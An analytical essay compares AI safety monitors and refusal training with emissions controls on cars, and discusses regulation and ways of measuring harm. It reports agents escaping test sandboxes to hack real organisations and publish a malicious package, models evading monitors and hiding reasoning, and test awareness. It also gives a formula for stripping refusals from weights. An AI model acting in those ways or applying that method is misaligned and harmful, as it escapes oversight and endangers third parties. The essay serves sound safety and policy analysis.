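Better training is easier to identify, because it can reduce over-refusal and unsafe answers together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, across a broad set of difficult prompts, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. The safe-completions method had already made GPT-5's answers safer and more helpful. Improvements like these make refusals less of a drawback, so developers have less reason to replace them with monitors.

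A developer may also change its mind about what is too dangerous. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI argued that broad access to dual-use cybersecurity help did more good than harm, because models were still better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. It therefore let people use the model to look for flaws in code but prohibited long automated attacks on other people's systems. A model trained under this policy would refuse less because OpenAI had judged the work acceptable, rather than because a monitor would catch it.

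### Restrictions on what the model does by itself

Refusal training deals with harmful requests from users. As models take on long tasks with little supervision, developers also want to prevent them from taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as deleting files or breaking into another system to finish a job. To prevent such actions, OpenAI puts the internal restriction first, calling training the model to behave well the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. It says its goal is for future models to behave well enough that the monitor never has to act.

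OpenAI still runs that monitor on nearly all of Astra's work with outside tools, which uses significant computing power. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a task. But Astra sometimes evaded such monitoring in tests when OpenAI instructed it to, and it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore has a practical reason not to let the monitor replace training.

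Microsoft has proposed a similar priority for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 report in THE Journal, describes a draft code that puts human control above capability, independence and finishing the task. A model that follows the code must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft would thus accept some loss of performance to keep a restriction inside the model, whereas the comparison with cars predicts that developers will try to avoid such losses. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

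## Why harm is harder to recognise than a pollutant

Developers keep refusal training alongside their monitors partly because a monitor can make mistakes that a catalytic converter can't. A converter acts on a few known molecules, while a monitor has to classify text by what someone could do with it.

### The same text can help or harm

Carbon monoxide is the same molecule whichever car emits it, so regulators could limit it in grams per mile and a laboratory could measure whether a car complied. The harm in a piece of text depends on how the reader uses it. Anthropic gives two medical examples in its explanation of Fable 5's biology safeguards. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with work like this could look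 much like one from someone planning a weapon. Anthropic adds that skilled attackers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

A more accurate classifier can't fully solve this problem. Suppose 1,000 vaccine researchers and one attacker send exactly the same request. A monitor that reads only the request and the answer must give all 1,001 people the same verdict. If π is the share of senders who intend harm, H is the harm from one misuse and B is the benefit of one legitimate answer, blocking is the better choice when

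πH > (1 − π)B

Here the monitor should block the request only if the harm from one misuse would be more than 1,000 times the benefit of one answer. That is unlikely for a question about food poisoning but quite possible for one about growing a dangerous virus. Anthropic defended its near-total block on biology at launch similarly, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic.

Unlike a catalytic converter, which works equally well whoever is driving, a monitor may need to take account of who the user is. If the developer vets its users, π should be much lower among those it approves, and the same request can go through. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes for vetted customers for this purpose, but these do little for a legitimate researcher who can't get approval, and an attacker might work at an approved laboratory.

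A developer can also limit what an answer contains, regardless of who asks for it. Regulators set the same exhaust limit for cars on crowded streets and empty roads, even though exhaust does more damage on a crowded street. The safe-completions method of Yuan and colleagues likewise assesses the answer rather than the user's intent. Such a rule is easier to apply, but it gives the vaccine researcher and the attacker the same restricted answer.

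Models also apply such rules unevenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of prompts that varied the apparent intent behind the same task. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across versions of one task, and a minor rewording could change the response.

### Converting and withholding

When a catalyst turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, the driver loses nothing, because exhaust is waste. A model's text is the product, so when a monitor blocks an answer, the user loses the useful parts along with the harmful ones. If the monitor blocks a harmless answer by mistake, the user loses all of it for no benefit.

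Falling back to a weaker model reduces the loss, but that model may have looser restrictions. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that the main model would have refused. However, the weaker models may not be able to give as much dangerous help.

The fallback can also be easier to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The blogger paddo wrote that every successful attack on the September model went through the fallback, which is true of Anthropic's coding tests but not of all its tests. In the harder coding test, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In browser tests, 21 of 29 successful attacks came through a fallback, though only about 16% of attempts did. On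 a broader benchmark, attacks succeeded at about the same rate on both routes, 0.06% for the fallback and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

Partial answers give users the harmless part of a response. For example, a model might explain the general principles to a vaccine researcher but leave out the laboratory procedure. But *OpenSafeIntent* found that even abstract answers could be unsafe. Some models failed to recognise that a prompt called for a restricted answer, and others recognised this but did not restrict the answer.

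Monitors for AI agents come closer to converting harmful actions into safer ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. When it blocks an action, the system sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system passes the decision to the user, or ends the task if no user is available.

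In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If every block ended the job, a job of 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of ending by mistake:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Because the agent can usually find another way, a mistaken block typically means one extra attempt. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and the user chose what to do next, so the report stayed private and the work could continue. Recovering from a block this way requires a harmless route to the same goal, which doesn't exist when the request is for instructions to make a nerve agent.

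### Attackers and models adapt

People can rephrase a request that a monitor has blocked, whereas exhaust doesn't change to get past a catalyst. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically find ways around defences that once worked, and they redesigned Anthropic's monitor in response. Testers had found four jailbreaks that got answers to every test question from the older system, taking an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. A single jailbreak is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break, and testers needed an average of only 33 hours to find serious weaknesses in the later two-stage design.

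Attackers who evade a monitor may also get worse advice from the model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise that can get past a monitor, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But the drop depended on the disguise, and a better one might barely reduce the model's accuracy.

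Developers can respond by retraining the monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve its classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so its miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

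The monitored model may adapt as well. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers in rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing side tasks without detection. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

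Training can accidentally encourage a model to evade monitors. If a developer lowers the model's score in reinforcement learning whenever a monitor flags it, the model can improve its score by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company modified a monitor for its training environments to avoid this incentive. Anthropic had also found that some training runs accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Partly for this reason, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April 2026.

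A model's written reasoning often reveals its plan before it acts. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reading this reasoning is an effective way to detect misbehaviour, but different training methods or larger models could make the approach less reliable.

Greater ability doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) followed small open-weight models through training and found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between the two. As one model got better at mathematics, its mathematical reasoning became easier to monitor, while another's became harder. These models had about 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger ones.

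### A monitor that has to understand what it reads

A larger engine may need a larger catalytic converter, but the chemistry stays the same. A monitor is a learned model, and it may need to be more capable when the model it checks is given harder tasks. People can't easily replace it, because AI agents can produce too much text for them to read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Its three investigators found about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Semafor compares the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels and reports that METR used AI to analyse the material.

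A weaker model can still monitor a stronger one if the job is narrow enough. Cunningham and colleagues protected Claude Opus 4 with classifiers built from the much smaller Haiku models, and testers found few serious weaknesses. Recognising that an answer describes how to make a weapon generally takes less expertise than writing that answer. Probes may reduce the skill gap further, because they use the stronger model's activations.

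The gap matters more when a monitor has to find something subtle. Anthropic used older models to check its training environments for loopholes that would let a model earn rewards by cheating, but these models missed some that Mythos 5.1 later exploited. Anthropic found that weaker models caught more of these loopholes when given much more computing power and better instructions, so a developer can make up for some of a monitor's missing skill by spending more.

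METR (2025) tried to measure directly how well monitors catch models that try to evade them. It gave a model a doctoral-level problem in one science, such as chemistry, and had it try to convince a monitor that the work belonged to another, such as physics. According to an AI-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI monitorability research shows reasoning traces boost detection of surreptitious behavior*, METR found that agents capable of longer tasks were better at both monitoring and evading monitors. If that is right, a developer that upgrades its model but not its monitor will catch a smaller share of evasion attempts.

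OpenAI has used one of its most capable models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor its own coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding because employees can report only what they notice. Using a similar model as the monitor reduces the skill gap between monitor and agent, but both may have the same blind spots.

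A sufficiently skilled monitor can still reach the wrong verdict. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

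Anthropic later ran the record of this incident through a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to classify the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%, which shows that it could recognise the attack. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. Their first account said that Claude believed it was in a simulation, and in September the company acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote.

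Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would let other attacks go unnoticed. In another of the incidents, the same monitor flagged an internal research model only because the model had written about the harm it caused.

### When damage comes before detection

A monitor can cut off a chatbot's answer before the user has read much of it. But when an agent deletes files, sends data or publishes software, a monitor that reviews the session afterwards can only report the damage. Mythos 5's package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to reach a database.

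OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. The sessions in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a review after the session could easily have come hours too late.

In practice, detection took much longer. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its agents still ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

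Anthropic had deliberately turned off its usual classifiers for the hacking exercises, so its incidents are not examples of those classifiers failing. To find out what different monitors would have done, it ran them on the records of the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
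| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Review afterwards, using Opus 4.8 | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it from the written reasoning |

The cybersecurity classifiers look best, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a properly isolated exercise just as quickly, so the result doesn't show that they could tell a real target from a simulated one. Auto mode struggled with the research model because it was instructed to allow normal activity in such exercises, and this attack looked very much like one. As with the vaccine researcher and the attacker, the same commands could be legitimate or harmful depending on facts outside the text.

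An agent's many steps can help a monitor that blocks actions before they run. If an attack needs k harmful actions and the monitor blocks each with probability d, the chance that all of them get through is

(1 − d)ᵏ

If an attack takes five actions and d is auto mode's block rate, the chance that every action gets past the monitor is about 0.5% when d is 66% and 70% when d is 7%. The formula assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, but a monitor that has misunderstood the whole situation may miss every step. It also assumes that the agent gives up after a block. In Anthropic's limited tests, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

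Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. In August it introduced a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier reliably caught the behaviour in the earlier incidents, but Anthropic built it in response to them, so new kinds of incident will be a harder test.

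Even a check before every risky action misses some harm. Auto mode's classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

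People approving each action may do worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. They were probably less careful because they weren't protecting their own work, but ordinary Claude Code users also approve 97% of approval requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

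## Removable monitors, stolen models and the lack of an agreed limit

A monitor works only while it is running. Exhaust controls had the same weakness, and many American drivers disabled them. In 1979 federal inspectors examined 2,499 vehicles and found that 18.0% had at least one emission control removed or disabled, according to EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980). Another 46.5% showed signs of possible tampering, and only a third had every control in place and apparently working.

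Later surveys found similar rates of obvious tampering. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) reported that the EPA had found tampering in more than a quarter of the 1,800 cars it checked in six states. The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985) reported that, of 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 cities, 22% had obvious tampering and 14% were running on leaded petrol although they needed unleaded. In another 29%, inspectors couldn't tell whether the damage was deliberate, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 22% to 51%.

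The surveys counted any disabled control, not just missing converters. Some drivers undid the detuning rather than the after-treatment. According to the magazine article *Tampering with auto emissions*, they altered the exhaust recirculation, the fuel mixture or the delayed spark in the mistaken hope of better performance.

The article called leaded petrol the worst offence because it ruins the converter. It was also about seven cents a gallon cheaper. The EPA estimated that disabling a converter could raise a car's emissions by up to 800%. If all the misfuelled cars in the 1985 survey had reached that worst case, average emissions would have more than doubled:

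1 + 0.14 × 8 = 2.12

Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act prohibits removing or disabling emission controls, according to an EPA document on replacement converters. In the mid-1980s the federal ban covered manufacturers, dealers and garages, but not drivers who altered their own cars. Congress extended it to everyone in 1990. Enforcement was difficult because most tampering happened after the sale. In *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979), GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that active federal enforcement would need a large staff and was probably impractical. EPA (2020) reported stepping up enforcement because people were still widely removing controls.

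Volkswagen instead built the cheating into its cars at the factory. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of selling about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving the cars.

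AI tests have a related weakness that can arise without anyone programming it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested or graded, and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test could refuse more requests during the test than in ordinary use.

### Copies without a monitor

A customer of an AI service can't remove the monitor, because it runs on the provider's computers. But the provider can leave it off, and outsiders may have no way of knowing. Constantin reports that during the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 contractors had access. Anthropic later searched the exchanges with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams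 or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company said that discovering the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biology requests. Testers also run unguarded copies on purpose. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5, running without its cybersecurity safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet.

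In all these cases the model stayed on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so someone could eventually restore the monitor or cut off access. That is no longer possible once someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model privately without a monitor and make more copies.

Anthropic judged in June that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biology capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. It gave no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether "significant" means 5% or 50%.

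Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised Anthropic for still protecting its model weights to the ASL-3 standard, which does not aim to stop nation-states. He also discusses distillation, in which another model is trained on Claude's answers. This requires no break-in, and the new model might learn to do dangerous work but have none of Claude's safeguards.

### Restrictions that travel with the model

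Developers of open-weight models deliberately publish the weights. Some also publish a separate monitor, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but an attacker can leave it out. Developers can't update or recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if testers discover a dangerous ability. Their only lasting safeguards are those inside the weights, so they face pressure to strengthen these internal restrictions rather than replace them with output-side monitors.

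Refusal training is a weak safeguard here. Maskey, Dras and Naseem removed most correct refusals by taking a single direction, r, out of a model's activations while it was running, and someone with the weights can make much the same change permanently. If a layer adds Wx to the activations, where W is a table of weights and x is the layer's input, the attacker replaces W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Here r has length one, and rᵀW picks out the part of W that writes in the refusal direction. Once that part is subtracted, the layer can't add anything in that direction. The attacker needs some example requests to find r, but doesn't have to retrain the model.

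Unlearning is not much more durable, because further training quickly undoes it. Of the methods O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried, only filtering the original training text held up well, and it may make the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

The same differences matter to a developer that keeps its weights private but worries about theft. Suppose an attacker has a chance s of stealing the weights and otherwise has to use the monitored service. The model answers a share p of harmful requests, and the monitor misses a share q of those answers. Once the thief has modified it, a stolen copy answers a share p′. On average, the share of the attacker's requests that succeed is

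(1 − s)pq + sp′

If p is 5% and q is 2%, the monitored service lets through 0.1%. If the chance of theft is 1% and the stolen copy answers everything, the average rises to about 1.1%. Even a perfect monitor would remove less than a tenth of that risk, so the developer would do better to focus on protecting the weights.

Stricter refusal training would hardly help either, because the thief can remove it. Fear of theft is a good reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model instead, but developers that want to sell that knowledge to vetted laboratories have a strong reason to leave it in.

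### A limit in grams per mile

US regulators could compare any two cars because they measured the emissions of both in grams per mile on the same test. The EPA tested cars before production, on the assembly line and after several years on the road. *In-Use Emissions of 1980 and 1981 Passenger Cars* (1982) describes one such programme, in which the agency ran the federal test on 1,328 vehicles, mostly recent models obtained at random from private owners.

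Fitting a converter did not guarantee a clean car. In the early 1970s the EPA had found that half of cars exceeded their emissions limits within a year of going on the road, and it found the same after converters arrived. But the EPA could detect these failures, and it traced them mainly to poor maintenance and tampering, not to faulty designs.

AI has no equivalent. The closest measure is the share of harmful requests that get through, but this depends heavily on who writes the requests. With its monitor off, GPT-5.6 Sol gave few unsafe answers to severe biology prompts, yet the best automated jailbreak removed almost all its resistance to hacking tasks. Failures also can't be counted equally, since one harmful answer might help with a minor fraud and another with a pandemic.

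Each company sets its own thresholds instead of following a common limit. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member has published a framework covering advanced cyber threats, but that setting thresholds and testing for them can be difficult.

A company can also change its own threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" an attacker. According to Constantin, it now applies to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't reach the new threshold. Regulators relaxed the limits on car emissions too, but Ruckelshaus had to hold hearings and publish his reasons, and the relaxed limit applied to every manufacturer.

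Anthropic has proposed rules that would make such decisions easier to follow. In a June policy framework, it recommended that developers test their models for four listed kinds of risk, publish a summary of the results and issue a risk report at least every six months (Anthropic, 2026). Publication would let outsiders see when a company changed its threshold, but different companies' results would still lack a common unit.

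### Scoring a jailbreak

The June export controls on Fable 5 followed a jailbreak whose seriousness Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only cybersecurity, and scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
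- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Reviewers cannot lower the final level, but they may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. Anthropic says it would start deploying temporary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

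A jailbreak at each level is "several times" more serious than one at the level below, but Anthropic doesn't specify how many times. CJS-4 would be 27 times as serious as CJS-1 if the multiple is three, and 125 times as serious if it is five. Without that number, nobody can add up the levels or say how many CJS-2 jailbreaks are as bad as one CJS-3.

The score also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

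This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor measure of harm over time. A jailbreak's score falls as competing models improve, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed and more people are using such tools for attacks.

The scale also applies only to jailbreaks that someone has found and reported. It doesn't measure how many remain, how often attackers succeed in ordinary use, or what a stolen copy could do. It leaves out false positives, so a developer could lower its scores by blocking almost every question about computer security. Exhaust limits didn't cover fuel economy either, but the EPA measured fuel economy separately, and buyers could compare it.

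### What the European Union can require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule for these models. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Providers of open-weight models in this category have the same duties.

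Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

- demand documents and information from the provider
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the model and its source code
- require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk
- restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

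These are strong powers, but the Act doesn't set a maximum level of harm. Its one precise figure is a threshold for the computing used in training, which is more like the size of an engine than the pollution in its exhaust. Exceeding that threshold only brings extra duties.

A code of practice gives more detail on how providers can comply, and Anthropic lists it among the rules that its compliance framework covers. The code asks each developer to define its own levels of risk and explain which it considers acceptable. METR (2025) published an example of such a document, based mainly on the code, with placeholders for the developer to fill in. The Commission can challenge a weak answer, but it has no numerical limit to judge it by, like the 3.4 grams per mile set for car exhaust.

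### Forcing and verifying displacement

The 1970 limits forced carmakers to change because engine adjustments could not meet them, but the limits left the method open. Regulators checked the exhaust rather than the list of parts, so General Motors could remove exhaust recirculation from some California cars once its improved converter was good enough.

A regulator that can't measure harm is more likely to check which safeguards a developer has. Under such a rule, a developer gets no credit for showing that its monitor has made some refusals unnecessary. It may look careless if it loosens them, because there is no agreed measure it can use to show that users are as safe as before. The developer's safest course is to add the monitor and keep every existing safeguard, which is layering. A law requiring monitors would have the same problem, because it could make every developer install one without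 giving them a reason to loosen refusals.

Customers and competitors can still push developers to loosen refusals. General Motors fitted converters to small cars that could have passed without them, partly because the converters saved fuel. But the company had to keep every car within the emissions limit while it retuned the engines. No outside limit stops an AI developer under the same commercial pressure from loosening refusals further than its monitor can make up for. Loosening them that far would be a decision to tolerate more harm rather than a case of displacement.

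Governments can force enabled release, where safeguards make it acceptable to release a model, without an agreed unit of harm. They only have to keep the model off the market until its safeguards satisfy them. Displacement, where monitors replace restrictions on the model itself, requires comparing levels of harm.

Verifying displacement is easier than forcing it because it doesn't require an absolute measure of harm. A tester gives two versions of a model the same secret set of harmful requests, with the monitor off and then on, and only has to show that harm has not increased between versions.

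The main practical difficulty is that failures are rare. A single car test gives a reading in grams, but a single harmful request only succeeds or fails. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% get through, a tester would need about 3,000 requests with no failures at all. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes far more. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of requests needed for each version is roughly

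n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 23,500. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. An automated test could manage that many, but they would have to be realistic and varied, and the developer must not have trained on them.

The tester also needs access to the model without its monitor. Some developers already provide part of this access. Anthropic, for example, says it lets outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harm-avoidance training. The Commission could presumably ask for similar access when it evaluates a model.

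Even a careful test might soon be out of date. A car keeps its original converter unless someone tampers with it, but a developer can change a monitor's threshold overnight. Regulators would need something like the EPA's random checks on private cars, perhaps sending requests from ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't recognise as theirs. Attackers would also keep looking for requests that the test set didn't include.

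Finally, the comparison covers only people who go through the monitored service. Suppose a developer had filtered dangerous biology out of its training text, then put it back for a new model because a new monitor could block the answers. The test might correctly show that harm through the service had not increased, but anyone who stole the new model would get dangerous knowledge that the old model lacked.
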